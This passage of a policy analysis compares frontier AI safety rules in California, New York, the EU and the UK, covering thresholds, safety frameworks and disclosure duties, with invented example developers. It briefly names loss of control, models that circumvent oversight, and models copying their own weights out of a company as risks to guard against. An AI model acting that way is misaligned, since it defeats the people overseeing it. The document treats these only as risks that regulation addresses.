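The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Lost share value does not count as property damage, so a model that caused a stock market crash would not meet the $1 billion test through falling share prices alone.

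The words "single incident" exclude some serious harm. If a model helped with twenty unrelated poisonings that each killed five people, the 100 deaths would be twice the threshold, but no single incident would reach it.

The human oversight condition probably excludes more. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find weaknesses in a hospital network, write the attack software and choose targets, while a gang member approves each step. Even if 60 patients died, the attack would fall outside the second item because a human supervised it, and neither of the other items would cover it. The legislatures were evidently thinking of models that act alone, but a model that makes a human attacker much more capable may be just as dangerous.

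### Systemic risk in the EU

The AI Act defines systemic risk without a numerical threshold. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from a model's reach, or from its actual or foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through products and services that depend on the model.

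A company can't easily tell from this definition what to test for. The Code is more specific. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

Signatories must then look for other systemic risks that their model may pose. According to *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch AI policy organisation, they draw up a list from the types of risk in an appendix to the Code, which range from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. They then develop scenarios of how each identified risk might arise in the real world.

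| Harm | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered if the model gives expert-level help | Always assessed |
| Cyberattacks | Covered if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Always assessed |
| Loss of control | Covered | Always assessed |
| Murder, assault, extortion and theft by a model | Covered if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Not a separate category; may count as a risk to public safety |
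| Harmful manipulation | Not listed | Always assessed |
| Harm to fundamental rights or democratic processes | Not listed | Assessed if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk of the model |
| Minimum scale | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in one incident | No fixed number |

A developer that assesses only the risks listed in the state laws would overlook manipulation and skip the open-ended search for risks that the Code requires. It would also miss the hospital attack, which the Code covers because its category for offensive cyber capabilities includes the help a model gives to human attackers. A developer that follows the Code would examine most of what the states list, but it would still have to check its results against the states' figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

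### Three invented developers

Alder, Birch and Cedar are imaginary companies. Each released its first large model this autumn, offers it in all four places and has signed nothing. The New York entries apply from 1 January 2027.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5x10^25 FLOP | 2x10^26 FLOP | 2x10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue in the previous year | $5 billion | $100 million | $5 billion |
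| EU | Articles 53 and 55 | Articles 53 and 55 | Articles 53 and 55 |
| California | No duties under SB 53 | Basic transparency report; incident reports; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; whistleblower protections | Birch's duties, plus a safety framework, risk summaries and an anonymous channel for staff |
| New York | No duties under the RAISE Act | Basic transparency report; incident reports; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Birch's duties, plus a safety framework, risk summaries, registration and a share of DIGIT's costs |
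| UK | No statutory duties | No statutory duties | No statutory duties |

Alder has fifty times Birch's revenue but no duties under either state law. Its revenue doesn't matter there, because the $500 million test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers. Under the EU rules, Alder has the same duties as Cedar unless it persuades the Commission that its model is not among the most advanced. That is harder because the model was trained with five times the threshold amount of compute, although much larger rival models would help Alder's case. Alder also has reason to track its later training, because using a little more than another 5x10^25 FLOP to improve the model would make it a large frontier developer in both states.

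Birch has a model as big as Cedar's, and the EU treats the two alike. In California and New York, Birch's transparency report needs to give only the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Birch does not have to carry out risk assessments, or publish any it does carry out.

Birch's state duties are also weaker than they look, because the civil penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large frontier developers. If Birch ignored an incident-reporting deadline, it would break the law, but neither statute sets a fine for that. If a company with revenue like Cedar's bought Birch, Birch would probably become a large frontier developer at once, because the revenue test includes affiliates.

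Cedar has every duty in the table. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and send Cal OES and DIGIT summaries of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. California also invites frontier developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold, and its whistleblower rules protect safety staff who warn of catastrophic risk from any of the developer's foundation models, including smaller ones.

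### How many real models pass?

The best-documented count of models is for the lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a news report on the Commission's guidelines, cited figures from the research group Epoch AI, which had identified at least 201 models above that threshold and another 126 that might be.

Any model above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP is also above 10^23, so by those figures fewer than 327 known models exceeded either of the higher thresholds when Epoch counted. The true numbers were presumably far smaller, since each threshold takes at least ten times as much computing as the one before. OpenAI's o3 is a clear case, since the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter named it as an example of the models the chapter concerns in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

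Closed models are the hardest to classify because their developers seldom publish how much computing they used for training. A developer can calculate the total from its hardware and training time, or from the size of the model and the amount of data, but outsiders have to guess at those inputs. If their best estimate for a model is 8x10^25 FLOP and could be wrong by a factor of two, the true figure is between 4x10^25 and 1.6x10^26. The model is then above the EU threshold but could be above or below the state threshold.

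Official lists should eventually help identify which developers and models are covered. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. New York's DIGIT must publish the names of registered large frontier developers, but not of their models. California has no register of developers or models.

### Do the thresholds miss dangerous smaller models?

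A model's ability to help someone make a weapon does not depend on its developer's revenue, and it depends only partly on computing power. Newsom made the point about model size when he vetoed SB 1047. The European Commission also calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. Under recital 111 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the threshold is expected to change as algorithms and hardware improve. Better algorithms let a developer get the same abilities from less computing, so more capable models gradually fall below a fixed threshold.

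California's legislature said in SB 53's findings that the law should apply to "the very most advanced" systems and exempt smaller companies behind the frontier. This assumes that new dangers appear first in the largest models. If they do, the public can learn about them from a few rich companies' reports before cheaper models pose the same dangers. The assumption is reasonable for general abilities, which have tended to grow with scale. It is much less safe for specialised models. A model trained only on biological data, for example, may not count as a foundation model, because the law's definition requires a broad data set.

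A threshold based on computing power also has practical advantages over a test of dangerous abilities, which requires a finished model and gives results that depend on how hard the testers try. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must favour definitions that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify. Developers can apply a compute threshold early, but it is hard for outsiders to verify when the model is closed.

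The revenue test is harder to defend. Exempting small companies makes sense when they can't afford to comply, but a company that can afford 2x10^26 FLOP of training can surely afford to write a safety framework. Exempting Birch saves it little money and leaves the public without an account of how it manages the risks it shares with Cedar.

The EU's power to designate models is better than anything in the state laws because the Commission can use it without waiting for new legislation. But the Commission can designate only a general-purpose model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. That would include a cheap model that matches the leaders, but probably not a narrow model that is dangerous in one field and mediocre in everything else.

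## Can one safety framework satisfy every regime?

One framework can serve the EU, California and New York if the developer writes it to the Code's standard and adds several passages for the two states. Writing it to the states' standard and adding passages for the Code does not work, because the Code restricts what the developer may decide. California and New York require a developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk and to follow that description. The Code requires this too, but it also prohibits some decisions. For example, a signatory may not release a model unless it has found the model's systemic risks acceptable.

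Of the three invented developers, only Cedar needs a framework under state law. Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't mention frameworks, so in the EU a developer takes on the duty to write one by signing the Code. The UK has no law that requires a framework. Suppose Cedar now signs the Safety and Security chapter and wants a single document for all its regulators.

### The required contents

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lists the same ten in the same order. Commitment 1 of the EU Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework and lists some of its contents, but most of the substance is in later commitments and appendices. The table follows the states' order and takes the Code's requirements from the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy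 of the text on a website run by that non-profit. The last two rows have no counterpart in the states' lists.

| Subject | California and New York: the framework must describe this | The Code: the signatory must do this |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standards | How the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice | Keep the framework at least state of the art |
| 2. Risk thresholds | How it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached (Measure 4.1) |
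| 3. Mitigations | How it applies mitigations based on its assessments | Say what each tier requires (Measure 1.1); use safeguards that withstand attempts to bypass them (Measure 5.1) |
| 4. Deployment decisions | How it reviews assessments and mitigations when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin (Measures 4.1 and 4.2) |
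| 5. Third parties | How it uses them to assess risks and mitigations | Describe how outside input affects decisions (Measure 1.1); use independent evaluators, with exceptions (Appendix 3.5) |
| 6. Updates | How it revisits the framework, and how it decides that a changed model needs new disclosures | Describe the update process (Measure 1.1); assess the framework at least every 12 months (Measure 1.3) |
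| 7. Weight security | How it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders | Set and meet a security goal against defined kinds of attacker (Measures 6.1 and 6.2, Appendix 4) |
| 8. Incidents | How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | Track, document and report serious incidents (Commitment 9) |
| 9. Governance | What internal practices ensure that it carries out the framework | Assign responsibility for risk at every level and provide resources (Measures 8.1 and 8.2) |
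| 10. Internal use | How it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including models that circumvent oversight | Assess risk throughout a model's life, including the company's own use; no separate section required |
| Quality of testing | Not listed | Meet standards of scientific rigour, access, time and staffing (Appendix 3) |
| Forecasts | Not listed | Estimate when a future model will exceed the highest tier reached so far (Measure 1.1) |

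### What the states leave to the developer

How much risk assessment and mitigation Cedar must do under SB 53 depends mostly on what it promises in its framework. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, writes in its comparison of these laws that SB 53 requires large developers to assess and mitigate a list of risks, but the statute is less direct.

Item 2 shows how much freedom that leaves. Cedar's framework could treat a model as dangerous only if it can guide a complete beginner through every step of making a nerve agent. A model that supplied a trained chemist with the two steps he was missing would fall below that threshold, though it might be more dangerous in practice. California's Attorney General could argue that such a threshold does not identify capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", but the statute gives no standard for deciding when a threshold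 is too high.

A framework could likewise satisfy item 4 by stating that the chief executive reads the test results, considers the safeguards and then decides whether to deploy, because item 4 only calls for a review. Neither state law specifies what result should stop a release. Gluck notes that neither explicitly requires any particular test, so it is unclear how much testing a developer must do to comply.

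California and New York still set a minimum, because both define a frontier AI framework as documented technical and organisational protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. A page of principles about the importance of safety would not qualify, even if the company followed it, because it contains no protocols.

### What the Code fixes in advance

CSET wrote in July 2025 that the Code's safety chapter set a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices". The clearest example is the rule on acceptable risk. For each of the four risks that every signatory must assess, Cedar must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do and explain why its way of using them keeps risk acceptable. It must then apply the tiers with a safety margin.

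Suppose Cedar decides that a model reaches its second tier for cyberattacks when it solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and its new model solves 36. Under a state framework that contains only the number 40, the model is below the threshold and Cedar can release it without the second-tier safeguards. Under the Code, Cedar must also consider how wrong that score could be. Its testers may have missed a technique that real attackers would use, or users may connect the model to better tools after release. If Cedar's engineers think better tools would let the model solve six more tasks, Cedar would struggle to justify treating it as safely below the threshold.

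Under the EU Code, if a model's risks are not acceptable, or soon won't be, the signatory must make them acceptable before going ahead. Possible steps include withholding the model, restricting access to it or recalling it, followed by more safeguards and a new assessment. New York's nearest equivalent was the release ban in the June 2025 bill, but the final Act omits that ban. According to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025), the bill would also have required safeguards against unreasonable risks of critical harm.

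The Code also regulates the quality of the tests behind these decisions. Evaluations must be reproducible, produce accurate results in the test setting, and provide some evidence of behaviour outside it. Testers must be at least as skilled at drawing out a model's full abilities as the people who might misuse it. If criminals could retrain a model to remove its refusals, a test showing that the original model refuses to help is weak evidence of safety. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and describes suitable qualifications for testers, such as a doctorate or three years' relevant work.

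On governance, the states ask for practices that ensure the company carries out its framework. The Code names four responsibilities: overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring how others manage it, and giving the board assurance that the system works. It also describes a sufficient arrangement, in which a board committee oversees risk and the executive who monitors it does not also run research or product development. Cedar may organise itself differently, but it must then show that its structure allocates the same responsibilities clearly.

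These requirements leave room for judgment. The Code does not specify what number or probability of deaths would be unacceptable. Cedar chooses its tiers and the AI Office judges its reasons, so the nerve agent threshold would fail because Cedar couldn't justify it. Much also depends on the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines by reference to best practice, the state of the art or more innovative approaches. As the state of the art advances, a test that was adequate in 2025 may be inadequate in 2027 without any change to the text. Even full adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act, according to the objectives in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

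### New York's demand for detail

Commentators differ on how much New York's stricter wording, "handles" and "in detail", adds to California's. Gluck suggests that the change of verb may make no practical difference, or may signal a modestly greater interest in what companies actually do. But her chart omits the bill's words "in detail" when quoting New York's duty, so her conclusion covers only the verb, which is the smaller of the two changes. METR reads New York as requiring a more detailed framework than California does, and the bill's text supports that reading.

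The Act does not specify how much detail is enough. A sensible minimum would state who does each thing, when, how often and what happens if a check fails. The June 2025 bill was more specific on some points. According to Cooley, it required a "safety and security protocol" that detailed testing procedures and designated senior compliance staff. Those requirements are not in the Act, and a court may hesitate to read them back into two general words. DIGIT could clarify this by regulation. The Act also mentions that DIGIT may consider having developers send it their frameworks, which would make those lacking detail easier to spot.

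New York requires more detail in the framework than the Code does. The Code's Measure 1.1 requires only a "high-level description" of the signatory's processes, with some specific additions. Details of tests and safeguards go in the Model Report, which the signatory sends to the AI Office for each model. A signatory could therefore have excellent security, explain it fully in the Model Report, and still publish a framework too general for New York.

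Illinois will add its own framework requirement on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of its law takes effect, according to METR.

### What a developer can import from standards

Item 1 of the states' list concerns national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer need not adopt any particular one, but Cedar can use this item to cite existing rules instead of writing its own. For example, it could state that it protects its model weights with the measures in the Code's Appendix 4, or with those in the RAND report on securing model weights that the Code mentions as guidance.

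Whether the Code is an "international standard" is debatable. It applies in many countries, but the Commission published it to support one region's law, and engineers usually reserve the term for the output of technical standards bodies. It might count as industry-consensus best practice, since most of the best-known developers have signed the chapter, but CSET's remark that the chapter goes well beyond existing practice is some evidence against that, at least as of July 2025. The label probably doesn't matter much, because item 1 doesn't stop a developer from incorporating a document that fits neither description, and the rest of the developer's framework can refer to the Code as well.

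Importing an outside standard into a framework can make that standard enforceable, because a large developer must comply with its framework. If Cedar's framework says that it follows Appendix 4, a departure from Appendix 4 becomes a breach of SB 53, and the Attorney General of California could enforce a text that is voluntary in Europe. The reference also gives Cedar no protection, because neither statute treats compliance with an outside standard as compliance with the framework duty.

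Cedar should also specify which version of the Code its framework incorporates. If it promises to follow the Code "as amended", it commits itself to future provisions it hasn't seen. An amendment to the Code might then count as a material modification of Cedar's framework, which Cedar would have to publish and justify in both California and New York.

Signatories to the Code may also be able to rely on international standards, according to one of its recitals, as far as those standards cover the chapter's provisions. If a technical body adopted a good standard for securing model weights, Cedar could cite it in California, New York and the EU.

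### One clause on model weights

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards, so all three regimes cover their security. Cedar might begin with this sentence:

> Cedar encrypts its unreleased model weights, limits access to staff who need it, and monitors for attempts by employees or outsiders to copy or alter them.

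This would probably satisfy item 7 in California because it describes cybersecurity practices and covers unauthorised modification and transfer by people inside and outside the company. It is also a real commitment, since Cedar would break its own framework if an engineer kept an unencrypted copy on a laptop.

In New York, the sentence is too thin. It does not say who decides that an employee needs access, whether Cedar ever withdraws that access, or what happens when the monitoring finds something. A better version would be:

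> Cedar encrypts every copy of its unreleased model weights in storage and in transit. The head of security approves each person's access and reviews the full list every six months. Two people must approve any change to the weights. If someone tries to copy weights to an unregistered device, the system blocks the transfer and alerts the security team, which investigates within 24 hours.

A reader can now tell what Cedar does, and the Attorney General can tell when Cedar fails to do it. But the clause still doesn't satisfy the Code, because it doesn't identify the attackers Cedar expects to stop. Security measures that stop a curious employee may not delay a professional criminal group for long.

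The Code requires signatories to set a "Security Goal" that covers at least two kinds of attacker. The first is a group outside any government, roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They have major attack infrastructure already, but no access to the target. Insiders are the other kind, and they include senior managers, industrial spies on the staff, and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company. Cedar must also consider other attackers it expects, given what its models can do now and are likely to do later. For a very capable model, that could include a foreign intelligence service. Cedar would have to add something like this:

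> Cedar designs these measures to protect its weights against a non-state group of about ten professional hackers with several months, a budget of €1 million and major attack infrastructure, but no existing access to Cedar. It also designs them to protect against hostile or careless insiders and its own models. Before training each new model, Cedar reviews whether to plan for stronger attackers.

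The new passage is short, but Cedar must do a lot of security work to support it. Appendix 4 calls for encryption with at least 256-bit security and for keys kept on a dedicated security chip. Software may decrypt the weights only for legitimate use and only in memory that does not retain them. The appendix also includes background checks on people who could access the weights, isolated environments for running models, training to recognise insider threats, and frequent mock attacks. Cedar may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It can leave most of these details out of the framework, since the Model Report must describe them to the AI Office.

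The wording of the new passage also matters in the states. If Cedar wrote that its measures "protect" the weights against such a group, any successful theft by ten hackers could look like a breach of its framework. Writing that it "designs these measures to protect" the weights commits Cedar to a level of effort, and matches the Code, which refers to the attackers that security measures are "intended to protect against".

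The state laws require more than the Code in one case. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable model. California and New York have no such exemption, so a framework that omitted security for this reason would be incomplete in both states.

### Deadlines and updates

A signatory must finish its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about its model, and at least two weeks before release. The notice is due within two weeks of the day the model crosses the EU threshold, or the day the company knows it will, so Cedar has at most six weeks from that day to finish its framework. The state laws set no separate date for a first framework, so the duty starts as soon as a company becomes a large frontier developer.

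All three regimes call for a yearly review. California and New York require Cedar to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The Code requires an assessment every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or sooner if Cedar has reason to think its framework no longer works. A near miss involving another company's similar model could be reason enough. The states require an earlier review only if Cedar's own framework does.

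The Code also specifies what the review must cover. Cedar must ask whether its processes suit its current models and those it expects to develop over the next 12 months. It must record every instance in which it failed to follow its framework, explain why, and, if more failures are a risk, plan how to prevent them. Recording failures is good practice. But failure to follow the framework is a violation in California and will be one in New York, so if Cedar uses one document everywhere, its European review could produce a written list of possible violations.

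The paperwork for changes is easier to combine. If Cedar approves a materially changed framework on Monday 1 March 2027, it must give the AI Office access to the full text within five business days, by 8 March. Both states require it to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, by 31 March. The Code's changelog, which explains how and why the framework changed, can supply most of that justification.

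### Does a framework for one regime satisfy the others?

Developers can start from an example framework that METR (2025) released in August 2025, with sample wording and blanks to fill in. METR based it mainly on the Code. By November, METR (2025) had added SB 53 as a secondary source, but warned that the result might not fully comply. It also said that it did not consider the example state of the art, or sufficient to reduce risks to acceptable levels. Using the Code as the main source makes sense, because adding California's subjects to a Code framework is easier than adding the Code's standards to a California framework.

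A framework that meets the Code would cover most of the states' list, but Cedar would still need to add these points:

- how it uses national and international standards;
- thresholds for autonomous murder, assault, extortion and theft, unless its tiers for loss of control or cyberattacks already cover them;
- how it decides that it has changed a model enough to publish a new transparency report;
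- how it identifies critical safety incidents, as the states define them;
- how it manages the risks of using its own models internally.

The last point is the most substantial. The Code applies its rule on acceptable risk to a company's own use of a model, and signatories must assess risks continuously from development onwards. But it requires a full assessment only before a model goes on the market and when certain things change later. A company might use a model for months to write its code and run its experiments before selling access to it. California and New York both expect the framework to explain how the company manages risk in that period, including the risk that the model gets around the people supervising it.

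With those additions, the framework should be acceptable in California. For New York, Cedar would also have to replace its high-level descriptions with detailed ones, probably by moving material from its Model Reports into the framework. It could, within limits, redact details that would help an attacker.

A framework that satisfies only California could fall short of the Code on almost every row of the table. It might have no measurable tiers, safety margin, defined attackers, forecasts, standards for testing, or assessment of harmful manipulation. A framework written for New York would be more detailed, but describing weak safeguards in detail would not satisfy the Code either. Morrison Foerster advises developers preparing for New York to check whether they can reuse their existing frameworks. A company that already complies with the Code mostly can. A company that has written a framework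 only for California will find it easier to meet New York's requirements than the Code's, because it may have to change how it tests and secures its models before it can write a framework that the Code would accept.

### Do describe-and-follow rules reward vague promises?

Under the state laws, a company that promises more takes on more legal risk. Suppose Cedar writes that outside specialists will test every new model for 20 working days before release, while a rival writes that it "may consult external experts where appropriate". If Cedar cuts the test to 15 days to meet a launch date, it breaks the law. The rival can skip outside testing without breaking its promise. A competent lawyer would therefore advise Cedar to adopt the rival's vaguer wording.

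The rules on changing a framework do not fully prevent this. Cedar could weaken its promise, release the model a few days later, and publish the new framework and its justification within the 30 days allowed. The Attorney General might argue that the published version binds a company until it publishes another. That is the better reading, since otherwise the public could not know which promises were in force, but it is not explicit in the statutes.

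Defenders of the approach can cite the California legislature's findings, which AGORA reproduces. Lawmakers wanted "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" and expected greater transparency to advance accountability and competition. On this view, vague promises are useful evidence because every large developer must address the same ten subjects. A customer or journalist can compare Cedar's sentence with its rival's and ask why the rival won't commit to any testing.

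The defenders also argue that nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, so a statute that named the tests of 2025 would soon require the wrong ones. According to the Code's own recitals, finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge".

That is a good argument against writing specific tests into a statute, but a law can instead require companies to justify their choices against the current state of the art and let a regulator judge the justification, as the Code does. The regulator needs expert staff for this, and the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. California's SB 53 gives no agency the job of judging whether a framework is good enough, so it relies more on public pressure, which works only if customers, investors or legislators react to what they read.

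New York's two extra words, "in detail", may reduce vagueness more than the defenders' arguments do. The rival's sentence about consulting experts "where appropriate" is probably lawful in California, but from January it may be unlawful in New York even if the company keeps its promise, because it does not describe in detail how the company handles anything.

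## What must be published, and what goes only to regulators?

When Cedar releases a model, California and New York require it to publish a short account of the model's risks. The Code requires Cedar to give the AI Office a much longer account, the Model Report, but to publish a summary of it only in some cases. Both states also collect confidential summaries of the risks from models that Cedar uses internally, and New York keeps a register of large developers.

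### One model from first use to release

Suppose Cedar's engineers start using a new model in February 2027, and Cedar releases it in the United States and the EU on 1 June. Cedar has signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, has already published its framework on its website, and assesses the risks of internal use every quarter.

| Date in 2027 | What Cedar must provide | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
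| By 1 January | Registration and disclosure statement | DIGIT |
| By 30 April | Summary of internal-use risks, January to March | DIGIT, and Cal OES if Cedar uses the same schedule there |
| Before release on 1 June | Model Report | AI Office |
| By release on 1 June | Transparency report | The public |
| If needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk | Summary of the Model Report | The public |
| By 30 July | Summary of internal-use risks, April to June | DIGIT, and Cal OES if Cedar uses the same schedule there |

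Cedar owes no transparency report in February, because the state duty starts when a developer makes a model available to a third party. Giving outside testers access doesn't trigger the duty if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A release to twenty business customers does trigger it, even if Cedar never offers the model to the general public. Calling that release a trial probably wouldn't exempt it, because customers who pay to use a model for their daily work are hard to describe as evaluators.

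A later European launch would change the order. If Cedar waited until September to release the model in the EU, Americans could read the transparency report three months before Cedar had to send the Model Report to the AI Office.

### The transparency report and the Model Report

Besides the basic facts that even Birch must publish, such as the model's languages and intended uses, Cedar's transparency report must summarise four things:

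- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework;
- the results;
- how far outside evaluators took part;
- what else it did to follow the framework for this model.

Cooley notes that New York's June 2025 bill didn't require such a report. The amendment added the requirement, which was taken from California. Both states let a developer put the information in a larger document, such as the system cards or model cards that many companies already publish. California encourages, but doesn't require, developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures.

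According to METR, the Model Report must describe the model's architecture, capabilities and intended operation, and document how the signatory identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks. It must also describe the involvement of any independent evaluators and justify the signatory's view that the remaining risks are acceptable.

The two reports can therefore describe the same test very differently. In the earlier example, Cedar's model solved 36 of 100 hacking tasks, and the next risk tier began at 40. In the transparency report, Cedar could probably write only that it had tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, found it below the relevant threshold and used an outside firm for part of the work. New York's requirement for detail doesn't change this, because the words "in detail" apply to the framework, not the transparency report. A reader might find the threshold of 40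 in the framework but never see the model's score of 36.

Cedar has to defend its conclusion in the Model Report, which it could hardly do without giving the score and explaining what would happen if better tools let the model solve six more tasks. The report must also cover harmful manipulation, which is not on the states' list of risks.

The AI Office may be the only outside reader of all this. METR explains that Measure 10.2 of the Code requires a signatory to publish summaries of its framework and Model Report only if, and as far as, publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Cedar might have to publish, for example, if companies that build on its model needed to know which safeguards stop working when they retrain it.

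That matters little for Cedar, because California already requires it to publish a transparency report, which Europeans can read online. It matters more for Alder, whose model is above the EU threshold but below the states' threshold. If Alder signed the Code, the AI Office would receive a full Model Report, but the public might receive nothing.

### Confidential summaries of internal use

A model can be dangerous before its release, for example if it copies its own weights to an outside server. The summaries of internal-use risk are meant to cover that period and are due every three months by default.

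New York's Department of Financial Services has set more exact dates. National Law Review reports that its current guidance requires each summary within 30 days of the end of a calendar quarter. Cedar's first summary is probably due by 30 April 2027, since the Act is not in force during the last quarter of 2026.

California lets a developer choose its own reasonable schedule, so Cedar can adopt New York's dates in California by notifying Cal OES in writing, and send the same document to both states' offices.

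Developers must file only summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and only of those that concern internal use. WRFA, a New York radio station, overstated this duty when it reported that they must file "quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks". Neither statute specifies how often a developer must make an assessment. If Cedar's framework promised one only when a model first entered wide use inside the company, Cedar might have nothing to summarise in some quarters.

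The statutes put these summaries in a separate provision from the transparency report, require each state office to set up a confidential channel for them, and exempt them from public-records requests. Gluck nevertheless writes that developers must publish them in the transparency report, and her reading has some basis. Cedar's framework must cover internal use, so an internal-use assessment may also be a catastrophic-risk assessment under the framework. When Cedar releases the model, its transparency report must summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments made under the framework. On a literal reading, Cedar might have to publish in June some of what it told the two offices confidentially in April.

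Both offices must restrict which of their staff can see the summaries, but New York's may share them more widely. Under the New York State Senate's text of the amended Act, DIGIT may pass the summaries to other government entities and must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who enforces the Act. The sharing clause in AGORA's copy of SB 53 covers incident reports and reports from employees, but doesn't mention these summaries. A frank summary is therefore riskier for Cedar in New York, especially if it reveals that Cedar broke its own framework.

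### New York's disclosure statement

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with DIGIT and pays its share of the costs. This requirement, which California lacks, resembles a licence, but DIGIT does not have to judge a model's safety before accepting the statement.

The statement must give the developer's names, its main address and New York offices, and three people whom officials can contact. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. If the company is publicly traded, the statement need only list owners of 50% or more.

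Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes owner or the reported information changes materially. A private company that frequently raises money may have to file much more often, because adding an investor with a 5% stake would probably count as a material change.

The Act doesn't specify whether DIGIT's public list of registered developers may name their owners. The exemption from public-records requests covers incident reports and internal-use summaries but does not mention disclosure statements, so a private company can't assume that its list of investors will stay secret. Other exemptions in the public-records law might still protect that list.

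The Act divides the cost of administering it among large developers in "pro rata shares", but doesn't state whether these depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*, a Ukrainian news report, gives an unconfirmed figure of $10.4 million for the state's budget to implement the Act. As a rough guide to scale, if DIGIT recovered all of it equally from ten developers, each would pay $1.04 million, or about 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold.

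### Redactions, misleading statements and records

California and New York allow the same redactions in published documents. A developer may remove information if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows.

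If Cedar's framework named the software that detects attempts to copy its weights, Cedar could black out the name and explain that attackers might use that information. But it could not black out the result of a failed safety test just because it was embarrassing.

No official has to approve a redaction, and neither state's office automatically receives the unredacted document. A separate New York bill would require large developers to hire an outside verifier each year to check, among other things, that redactions comply with the Act.

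Most of what Cedar leaves out of a transparency report won't count as a redaction, because the law requires only summaries. If Cedar publishes 200 pages of test results with ten lines blacked out, it must explain those redactions and keep the missing text for five years. It would have fewer duties if it published only a two-paragraph summary, because the redaction rules don't require it to explain what the summary omits or to keep the full results.

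Two bans on misleading statements partly make up for this. In both states, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework. Neither ban is limited to published reports, so both appear to cover interviews, advertisements and confidential filings.

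For example, Cedar could truthfully write that a score of 36 was below its threshold of 40. Writing that it was "far below" the threshold could be misleading, particularly if Cedar's engineers expected better tools to raise the score above 40. The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so sincerely believing a careless claim isn't enough.

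METR reports that the Code requires signatories to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, whereas the states' five-year rule applies to information that a developer has redacted. Cedar would be wise to keep its test results too, because it can't show that a public claim was reasonable without the evidence behind it. National Law Review advises developers to keep their evaluations, records of mitigations and approvals, and support for public statements.

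### Can one document serve everyone?

Cedar should write the Model Report first and then cut it down for the public. It could keep the main test results and the account of outside evaluators, and remove technical details that would help a competitor or attacker. It would then add the basic facts the states require and any assessments of risks the Model Report doesn't cover, such as theft by a model acting alone. California and New York should both accept the result. If Cedar also kept a section on manipulation, the document could probably serve as the Code's public summary whenever Cedar had to publish one.

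Starting from the transparency report would save much less work. Cedar would still have to describe the model's architecture, document its risk analysis and justify its decision to accept the remaining risks. Cedar also needs a separate document for the internal-use summaries, because they are due every quarter whether or not it releases anything.

This table shows who would receive what if Cedar provided only what the rules require.

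| Information | The public | Cal OES | DIGIT | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for catastrophic risk before release | Summary | Public summary | Public summary | Detailed account |
| Reasons for accepting the remaining risk | Not required | Not required | Not required | Yes |
| Assessment of harmful manipulation | Only if the Code requires a public summary | Not required | Not required | Yes |
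| Risks from internal use | Possibly, in the transparency report | Regular summary | Regular summary | No regular summary |
| Major owners | Unclear | Not required | Yes | Not part of the Model Report |

### Public disclosure or fuller confidential reports?

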